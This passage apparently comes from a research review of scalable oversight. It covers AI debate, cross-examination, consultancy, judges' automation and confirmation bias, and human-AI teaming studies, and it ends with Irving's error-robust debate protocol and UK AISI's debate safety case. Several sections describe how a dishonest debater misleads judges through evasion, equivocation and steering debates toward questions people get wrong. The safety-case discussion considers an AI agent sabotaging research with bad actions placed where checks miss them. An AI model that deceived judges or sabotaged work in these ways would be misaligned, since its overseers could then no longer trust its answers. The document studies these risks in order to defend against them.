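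They compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and incorrect answers. In their debates, people who understood a question well stood in for advanced AI systems. One defended the right answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could mislead. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse even careful readers. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

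The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, not just a statistical edge. Their early free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters often won by being evasive. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one to take control of the discussion. Judges found it hard to remember which objections were still unanswered. The debaters tended to repeat their most persuasive points instead of narrowing the dispute.

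Dishonest debaters could also mislead by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making only true statements, which led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. On the transit question, a debater could compare designs only on cost per kilometre, with accurate figures, when the cheaper design runs where few people live. The honest debater then spent the debate attacking the other side's case instead of making their own. To prevent this, the team had both debaters present an argument at the same time and then object to each other's.

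Focusing each round of the debate on one disputed claim from the round before made it harder for debaters to change the subject. But each debater had only 250 characters for an argument, too few to define unfamiliar concepts precisely, and dishonest debaters took advantage of the ambiguity.

For example, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a full tub. A debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the side. In fact, the ice sinks just far enough to take up the space that the air occupied below the waterline, so the tub doesn't overflow. The trick is that "the iceberg's displacement" has two meanings:

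- If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow.
- If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase.

A dishonest debater can use an ambiguous term and defend each step of the argument by choosing the meaning that makes that step true. The honest debater can explain this, but the explanation is long and hard to follow, and in practice it didn't reliably persuade judges.

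### Cross-examination

The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no record of which step was later challenged, so it can't adapt its answer to the challenge.

In the iceberg debate, the honest side would ask an earlier copy of its opponent whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest side can accept that displacement increases and attack the next step. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest side can dispute that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest side can show the judge the contradiction. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest side can rephrase the question and then show the judge the evasion. The judge sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote, so asking the same question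 ten times takes almost none of the judge's time.

A dishonest debater has to decide every detail of their argument at the start or risk being inconsistent. This makes the error easier to show, because a judge who doesn't understand displacement can still see that the debater has used one phrase in two ways.

Cross-examination also extends the theoretical results on debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Some of these problems involve intermediate steps that are too large to describe to the judge. With cross-examination, an honest debater can ask about any small part of such a step, as though the opponent had written it all down in advance. The result assumes that both debaters know the same things.

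People can't be copied as AI systems can, so the team needed substitutes for copies of the debaters. In one version, a debater who thinks the opponent has changed their meaning can return the debate to the earlier point. The opponent confirms what they meant, and the two debate again from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back. In another version, debaters work in teams of two, and one partner waits outside, then answers the same question as the other after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The team hadn't tried this second version.

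Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but they don't report how much it improved judges' accuracy. They also worried that AI debaters might behave strangely in training, because each would have to be unpredictable to the opponent while matching its own earlier copies. AISI notes that more recent experiments with human debaters haven't used cross-examination, and lists replicating its benefits as an open problem.

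Even if it works well, cross-examination only catches debaters who contradict themselves or refuse to commit, so it does not protect a judge who is inclined to believe a false claim that a debater repeats consistently.

### Debates about texts the judge can't read

Most later experiments used reading comprehension instead of physics. The debaters could read a long story that the judge could not see, so they knew more than the judge even when the question was easy.

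The first results, from Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, showed that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer the questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that longer debates helped judges more than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges of debates between AI systems were up to 88% accurate, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

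Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, point out that most positive findings about debate come from experiments that withhold material from the judge. When judges have the same material as the debaters, debate can do worse than having the judge answer alone. Success when material is withheld may therefore show only that debate can correct a judge's ignorance.

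Jiang and colleagues also question whether the two sides should be opponents. In their alternative, two AI advisers that start with different answers look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either can change its answer. On questions that require expert knowledge, AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The comparison assumes that both advisers are trying to find the truth, so it doesn't show how the method would perform with a dishonest adviser, which is the case debate is meant to handle.

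### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing bias by choosing judges by their beliefs. They surveyed 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

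The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In a debate, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. The copies could cite both reliable web pages and misinformation, but the judges had no direct access to the sources. The judges then answered again.

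After removing incomplete and rushed sessions, the researchers had 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

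Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was statistically significant overall and for mainstream judges, but not for sceptical ones. (The caption to a chart in the paper calls the sceptics' result significant too, but the text gives a p-value of 0.2, and a lead of 4.7 points could easily be chance with about 220 sessions of each kind.)

Debate's lead over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant was right. Because its position was random, the consultant was wrong about half the time. Combining Rahman and colleagues' results for each case shows that judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If these figures stayed the same, a consultant that was right about 70% of the time would have made judges as accurate as debate did. Open consultancy, in which the consultant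 argues for the answer it believes, is therefore a tougher comparison for debate.

Another weakness is that debate may have done better partly because its judges were more capable or had more practice. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were only slightly more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before consultancy, which suggests that they didn't know much more about the claims, but they may still have been better at weighing arguments.

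It is also unclear how much bias there was to correct. Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than the mainstream judges. A general belief often doesn't settle a specific claim; for example, someone who trusts masks can still be wrong about cloth ones. The experiment shows that debate can help people with either set of beliefs, but it doesn't show that debate removed a large error caused by those beliefs.

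The judges' confidence better shows how debate affects people who are convinced of a wrong answer. The table shows how often judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one.

| Initial confidence in the wrong answer | Corrected after debate | Corrected after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| 40–70% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Above 70% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

The more confident judges were in a wrong answer, the less often debate corrected it. At the highest confidence level, consultancy corrected more errors than debate, although none of the differences between the two methods was statistically significant.

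Debate's clearer benefit was that fewer judges abandoned right answers. Among judges who were right and highly confident, 13.1% changed to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy. Among those who were right but unsure, the figures were 11.8% and 40.7%. Having an opponent in the exchange seems to have helped judges resist a misleading adviser more than it helped them correct their own mistaken beliefs.

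Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This was measured by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

### Judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that deals with some of these problems. Each of its 507 participants judged a single case, so practice on one method couldn't affect results on another. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about.

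Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two matching specific statements. In this example, one was that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements, and the participants chose again.

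Among the 92 people who judged the same statements before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 in consultancy, where the consultant argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer changed to the right one (35%), and only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer changed to the wrong one (11%). This is good evidence that the arguments themselves moved people towards the truth. Judges who became confused and guessed would also have improved, because the group started below 50%, but they would have been equally likely to switch whether they started with the right or wrong answer.

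The results for judges who started with the false general belief are the most relevant to bias. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among those who started with the true belief rose from 62% to 70%. With only 45 people in the first group, its gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the gain is real, debate corrected a large part of the error, but most of these judges still chose the false statement.

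These beliefs were also fairly easy to correct, because Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics on which people were unlikely to have strong views. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed mainly lacks a fact, and a debater can supply it by mentioning that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies missing information, and less when people have to revise an existing belief.

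When AI judges were instructed to hold the false beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13% to 8% and that of GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%. This is weak evidence about stubborn beliefs, because the models may only have been following the instruction to argue from a given perspective.

The debaters in this experiment and the one on COVID-19 weren't trained to persuade their human judges and didn't know what the judges believed. The results therefore show how people respond to ordinary arguments, not to arguments that training has selected because they exploit people's mistakes.

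Carro and colleagues also grouped the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into panels of three. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. This helped because more confident verdicts were more accurate. Individual verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all individual verdicts.

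However, the panels still reflected what most of their members had believed at the start. When at least two of the three had begun with the true general belief, the majority was right 83.3% of the time after the debate. When at least two had begun with the false one, it was right 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4% before the debate. In a separate part of the experiment, judges discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion helps with the card task because someone can offer an argument the others haven't heard, but these judges had already read the arguments for both sides.

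## What happens when the judge has already seen the AI's answer

The judges in the debates about COVID-19 and supersonic flight began with beliefs about the topic. Someone overseeing a real AI system may also believe that the system is usually right. The consultant in the COVID-19 experiment argued for a random answer, so judges gained nothing by trusting it. In practice, judges may know the system's answer and know that the system has a good record.

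Seeing the AI's answer before judging exposes a judge to two biases. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. When the AI is usually correct, automation bias can lead to confirmation bias, because a judge who already believes the AI's answer may then notice mostly what supports it.

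*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces: following bad advice, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

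Judges have some reason to trust the AI's answer. If an AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who knows nothing about the subject can also be right 75% of the time by always agreeing with it. But this judge approves every wrong answer too, so developers can't use the verdicts to decide which answers to reward. An oversight method therefore has to do better than both unaided judges and simple deference to the AI.

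### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people could do this with time and an internet connection. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Experts had written or adapted the questions so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the question itself.

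For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from the AI model GPT-4, with its reasoning, and gave a second estimate. The instructions described these answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 36 of the 48 were right. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without help from other AI systems, and gave a final estimate.

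About half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that differed between the options.

This guidance didn't help. Participants who had it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. In the first wave of 67 people, the guidance group did significantly worse. The gap disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid $15 for each correct answer.

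Poor guidance may be part of the explanation. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did pick up some signs of error. The guidance group's confidence rose as much as the other group's for wrong answers, and less for right ones. Paying people for accuracy didn't prevent the rise.

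A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), also describes ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%.

Seeing GPT-4's answers may have made people's errors more alike. Among participants who saw its answers without the guidance, scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If each person had a 74% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Participants must have tended to get the same questions right and wrong, probably in part because they had all read the same answers. Adding more such judges to a panel would do little to correct the AI's mistakes.

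Recchia and colleagues say their results apply only to the simple methods they tested, on two-option questions with judges who mostly weren't experts. Experts might do better, and so might people who read a debate of several rounds. The tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. But when they wrote, they knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading AI model as the consultant.

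### When finding nothing counts as support

In their explanations, many participants treated finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as support for it, which may explain why their confidence rose. One participant, who became more confident in a wrong answer about a medical condition, had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another worked through the guidance questions and took the results as confirmation because they agreed with GPT-4.

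Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A judge who finds nothing should then put the chance that the AI is right at

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.81, or 81%.

If the search would have exposed 90% of wrong answers, the figure would be 97%. Someone with no medical training who spends 20 minutes reading about surgery would probably expose closer to 30% of wrong answers, but may feel that they would expose closer to 90%.

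A judge who weighed the evidence correctly would also become less confident in wrong answers on average. Out of 100 wrong answers, the weaker search exposes 30, and confidence in those falls to zero. Confidence in the other 70 rises to 81%, so average confidence falls from 75% to 57%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to searches that found nothing.

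There are other possible explanations. GPT-4 gave only 12 wrong answers, and online sources may have been unusually misleading on those questions. Some participants may also have trusted its answer too little at first, then moved closer to the level of confidence its accuracy justified after doing research.

Research can have this effect when no AI is involved. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found across five experiments that searching online to check whether false news is true can make people more likely to believe it. However, in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and found them less credible after searching online. They had doubted the videos before they searched, so their research also moved them further in the direction they were leaning.

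### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer four-option exam questions with the help of an AI chat assistant. People and the assistant each got 57.2% right alone, but people using the assistant got 75.4%. Participants said they had cross-examined the assistant, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately.

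Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation. Participants sent fewer messages on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest.

The message counts are weak evidence for this, since people would probably send more messages about harder questions whatever their strategy. But the strategy does predict the score well. Suppose people know a share *k* of the answers and guess among the four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then

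*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.572,

which gives *k* = 0.43. If they accept the assistant's answer instead of guessing, and it is equally accurate on the questions they don't know, they get

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756.

That is almost exactly what they scored, without any need for them to catch the assistant in a mistake by questioning it.

This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and the AI's accuracy is *m*, the team beats the AI alone by *k*(1 − *m*). With *k* at 43%, the gain is 18 percentage points when the AI is right 57% of the time, but only 2 points when it is right 95% of the time. The share that people know also shrinks as questions get harder. On questions that no judge can answer unaided, *k* is zero and the judge catches none of the AI's errors.

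Bowman and colleagues' other task gives better evidence of real oversight. Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 words, too little time to read it. They got 48.6% right alone and 76.8% with the assistant, which got at most 66.9% by itself. Participants would rarely have known the answer beforehand, so the strategy can't explain this gain. They asked the assistant for quotations and searched the story for them, which let them check its claims quickly.

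Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment used questions that people could rarely answer alone. Each of the 192 participants had four questions on the same subjects as in the main experiment. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time, when chance was 50%. They could then question GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who did so got 69% right, significantly worse than the AI alone. Others first read AI-written arguments for both options, a kind of one-turn debate, and got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the AI's score.

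### When people and AI work together

These results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

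Whether combining people with AI helped depended strongly on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

The table compares results from the individual experiments. The last two rows are from a study that Vaccaro and colleagues use to illustrate the pattern.

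| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | 57% | 57% | 75% |
| Questions about a story, with a time limit (Bowman and colleagues) | 49% | 59% | 77% |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, with an AI chat (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 69% |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, with online research (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% | 75% | 74% |
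| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel reviews show why a weaker judge can reduce accuracy. Each review is either fake or real, so when the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the person is right and the AI wrong on 15% of reviews (0.55 × 0.27), while the AI is right and the person wrong on 33% (0.73 × 0.45). A person who overrules the AI whenever they disagree will therefore be wrong about twice as often as right in those cases. To help, the person needs some way to tell which disagreements they are right about.

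Practice might teach them this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 had told participants the right answers. Where participants received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. Where participants received both, the pair tended to do better, by 0.30, although this estimate is very uncertain. None of the studies varied feedback directly, so some other difference between them may explain the result.

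Bowman and colleagues also revealed the right answer after each question, which may have helped participants learn when to trust the assistant. But participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the task. As with selecting superjudges, developers could give this feedback only on questions with known answers, and would have to trust that the skill carries over to other questions.

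People don't always trust machines too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on courts that use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and found no sign that judges relied on it too heavily. The software had at most a modest effect on their decisions, and in one study its influence declined over time. These judges are experienced professionals with their own knowledge of each case, whereas the freelancers had little to check GPT-4's answer against.

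### Keeping the judge's view separate

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people and AI did worse together when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem.

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, every participant recorded a probability before seeing the AI's answer, and confidence in wrong answers still rose. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step, so the step may have helped somewhat. But a person who has only made a first guess about Lojban grammar has little reason to resist a detailed answer from an AI.

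Having people do their research before they see the AI's answer might work better. The ten people who worked without AI were right 73% of the time. If their errors were independent of GPT-4's, they would agree with it on about 62% of questions, and these shared answers would be right 89% of the time. Disagreements would show which questions needed more scrutiny. The real benefit would be smaller, because some questions are hard for both people and AI. Still, agreement is much stronger evidence that an answer is right when the person hasn't already read the AI's answer.

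In a fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues found a benefit from having raters judge sentences without seeing the AI's verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when they replaced its verdict with the majority verdict of unaided raters wherever its confidence was low. Giving raters the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. In a later round with more practised raters, showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

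This works only if the AI's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on a wider range of questions. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the AI and people combined were right 69.3% of the time, a gain too small for the experiment to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and no better than chance on questions about deception.

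Developers could also try to hide which answer the AI prefers by presenting arguments for both answers. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, people who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer than those who didn't, and were more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned the accuracy comparison. Participants could ask the AI for its view, so its preference was only partly hidden.

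Hiding the AI's preference can also make people too sceptical. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested whether showing people arguments for and against a claim reduces over-reliance on AI in fact-checking. According to Jain and colleagues, such arguments reduce over-reliance but make people trust the AI too little when it is right. In their own experiment, raters who saw a one-turn debate did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but no better when it was right. The raters may have ignored the debate.

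Replacing people with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier check can change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge can inspect the evidence.

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, so accuracy alone doesn't measure whether any of these remedies make people better at finding mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, most with expert notes on what is wrong. Some of the programming examples include an argument that reaches the right verdict on a program but misidentifies the error. Researchers can use this material to check whether a judge has found the actual flaw.

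Developers can't hide the AI's answer from a judge who can guess it. For example, a judge assessing whether a new model is safe to release knows that the model will probably say it is, and may also know that the developer hopes it is. Recchia and colleagues warn that this expectation could bias the judge before any debate or research begins.

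## Whether a method can survive errors nobody has located

Developers can hide an applicant's name or an AI's preferred answer only if they know that it sways judges. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving proposes a form of debate for biases that nobody has noticed. Developers assume a limit on how often people are wrong, but they don't need to know which answers are wrong.

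### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

Suppose people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. As in other forms of debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. After seeing the claim, Bob also chooses a set of questions, and if the debate reaches one of them, he decides the answer instead of a human.

In symbols, Bob chooses a rule R that gives a question x the value 1 if he may overwrite its answer and 0 if he may not. The rule must satisfy

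Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε

when x comes from an agreed distribution of questions, μ.

Bob doesn't have to know where people's real errors are, because if the assumption about ε is true, they are one of the sets he could have chosen. An argument that wins against every such set would therefore still win if someone corrected all the real errors. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions.

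For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 0.2%. People are then wrong on at most two questions, and Bob can overwrite two answers. Alice claims that a tram line will take more than four years to build. Both debaters accept that the last ten lines took seven years on average, so her argument depends on whether those lines are comparable to this one. Bob overwrites the answer to that question with "no", and Alice loses even if the lines are comparable.

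Now suppose Alice has three separate arguments, each strong enough to prove her claim. Planning approval takes five years, digging the tunnel takes five, and the manufacturer needs six to deliver the trams. Each argument rests on one question. Bob can overwrite the answers to two of these questions, but the third argument still proves her claim. If the claim were false, all three arguments would be unsound, and people's errors could make at most two of them look sound. Bob could overwrite the answers behind those two, and Alice would lose.

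This protection also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. If people wrongly reject one of her three sound arguments, Bob can defeat the other two. She needs five to be certain of winning, because people may be wrong about two and Bob can overwrite two more. In general, an honest argument may have to survive wrong answers to twice the fraction ε.

A loss for Alice therefore doesn't show that her claim is false. In the comments on UK AISI's alignment research agenda, Irving suggests that a debate should report uncertainty when some choice of an ε-fraction could flip the result.

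Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. They could then consider only sets of errors they can describe efficiently. "All forecasts of construction time" is easy to describe, but a bias might affect thousands of questions that share no obvious pattern. His intuition is that some useful guarantee would remain, but he isn't confident of it.

### Which questions count towards the limit

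Irving calls his protocol misleading until someone specifies the distribution μ. μ could cover the questions people ordinarily receive or the ones trained debaters lead them to. These may be very different because the debaters choose where a debate goes.

Suppose people are wrong on 100 of 10,000 equally common questions, an error rate of 1%. If Alice learns to steer half of her debates to one of those 100, people will be wrong in half of her debates. More generally, if the ordinary error rate is ε and no question comes up in debates more than *k* times as often as it ordinarily does, the error rate in debates is at most *k*ε. When ε is 1%, this limit is 10% for a *k* of 10 and 100%, which is no protection, for a *k* of 100.

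Training the model for approval had a similar but smaller effect in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where evaluators misjudged more of the model's programs afterward.

Bob's limit can fail in two ways. If it is 1% of ordinary questions, he may be able to overwrite almost every answer in a debate, because the strange questions that debaters ask might make up less than 1% of ordinary ones. Alice could then prove very little, even when she is right. If it is 1% of the questions that debaters ask, it may be too low to cover people's errors, because people may be wrong about half of those questions.

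Developers can run the trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but may not know how often each question ordinarily comes up. In both cases, as Irving points out, the error rate is still an assumption. An estimate based on the debaters' questions could also go out of date, because further training may change what they ask.

### A saved copy of Bob

Bob can't write out his set of questions, because his rule has to cover every question that might come up, and there are more possible strings of 100 letters than atoms in the observable universe. Irving's solution uses a saved copy of an AI system, as cross-examination does.

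Developers show Bob the claim and save a copy of him, which Irving calls Cliff. When Bob debates Alice, he can change an answer only if Cliff selects the question. After asking Cliff about a question, developers restore him to his saved state, so his answers can't depend on earlier questions. Before the debate, they also ask him about a random sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't select more than a fraction ε.

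To use the allowance well, Cliff has to predict, before the debate happens, which arguments Alice might make and which answers they would depend on. There could be a million leaf questions to consider. Irving says this could be very hard.

It might be easier to build up Cliff's choices as the debate goes on, but Irving doesn't know how. Different parts of an argument can depend on the same question, as when cost and construction time both depend on whether the route needs a tunnel. So developers can't simply divide the allowance between the branches and let Cliff plan for each one when the debate reaches it.

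### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on the UK AISI post, Wei Dai asked how developers would set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but for many of the questions developers would ask, there are no true answers to compare people's answers with.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers from larger teams with more expertise and time. Comparing these with ordinary answers would give developers some idea of ε if they also knew μ, which he considers hard to know. But this comparison would miss any error that the experts share.

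His other suggestion was that developers raise ε until debate stops making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing". It would give as much protection as the task allows, but developers would have no evidence that this is enough.

Wei Dai also suspected that Bob could overwrite every answer that matters. Suppose the debaters consult an oracle instead of a person, one that can correctly answer whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can do for all programs. Alice claims that a particular program stops, but she can't prove it. The oracle's answers about this program and related ones would help her, but they are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs, so Bob can overwrite them.

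This assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the claim, as he does in the version with Cliff. Wei Dai asked Irving to confirm the assumption, but Irving replied only about how to set ε, leaving the objection unanswered.

The objection applies to ordinary subjects too. Questions about one city's tram line make up far less than 1% of the questions people answer, so Bob could overwrite all of them. The assumption gives Alice no better protection, though this seems unfair to her, because people could be wrong about everything to do with that tram line and still be right about 99% of all questions.

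Developers could set a separate limit for questions about trams, but they would need evidence that people usually answer them correctly. If people underestimate nearly every construction time, no small ε would be correct for those forecasts. Alice would have to rely on other kinds of question, such as what is recorded about earlier lines.

### What the debate safety case assumes

UK AISI's debate safety case sketch, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, also assumes that people's systematic error is bounded. It sets out how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside the company is safe after training by debate. The sketch ignores random errors because they should average out during training. A model would imitate the human judges, so the sketch assumes a second bound, on that model's systematic error in representing their judgements.

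Buhl and colleagues suggest testing how accurately people judge trial debates. In mathematics, developers could compare verdicts with the truth. In fields without known answers, they could check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show known biases. Buhl and colleagues list the weaknesses of this evidence: accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, judges may have biases nobody knows about, and it is unclear how much systematic error is acceptable.

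How much error is acceptable depends partly on how much harm a few mistakes could do. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, but argue that sabotaging research would take many bad actions. For example, suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions and the agent performs 1,000 actions in total. If 1% are bad, the agent performs about 10 bad actions, which is too few, but if debaters have found questions that raise the rate to 10%, it performs about 100, which is enough.

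UK AISI's agenda adds that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, but an advanced model might choose where they occur. A model that chose carefully might need fewer bad actions to cause the same harm.

The sketch covers only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, to reduce the risk of bias. Moral and emotional biases may matter less there, but Buhl and colleagues still expect cognitive biases and reasoning failures. Irving's example of optimism about new safety schemes comes from the same field. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

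They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are probably biased. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, includes the open question of whether Bob could do this in prover-estimator debate. According to the list, people's biases are also highly correlated between judges and over time.

### Checking answers at random

Some later theory avoids Wei Dai's objection by counting errors differently. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study long computations that rely on a person's answers to many questions, and call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of those answers change. The limit on errors therefore applies only to the questions used in the computation, not to every question people might be asked.

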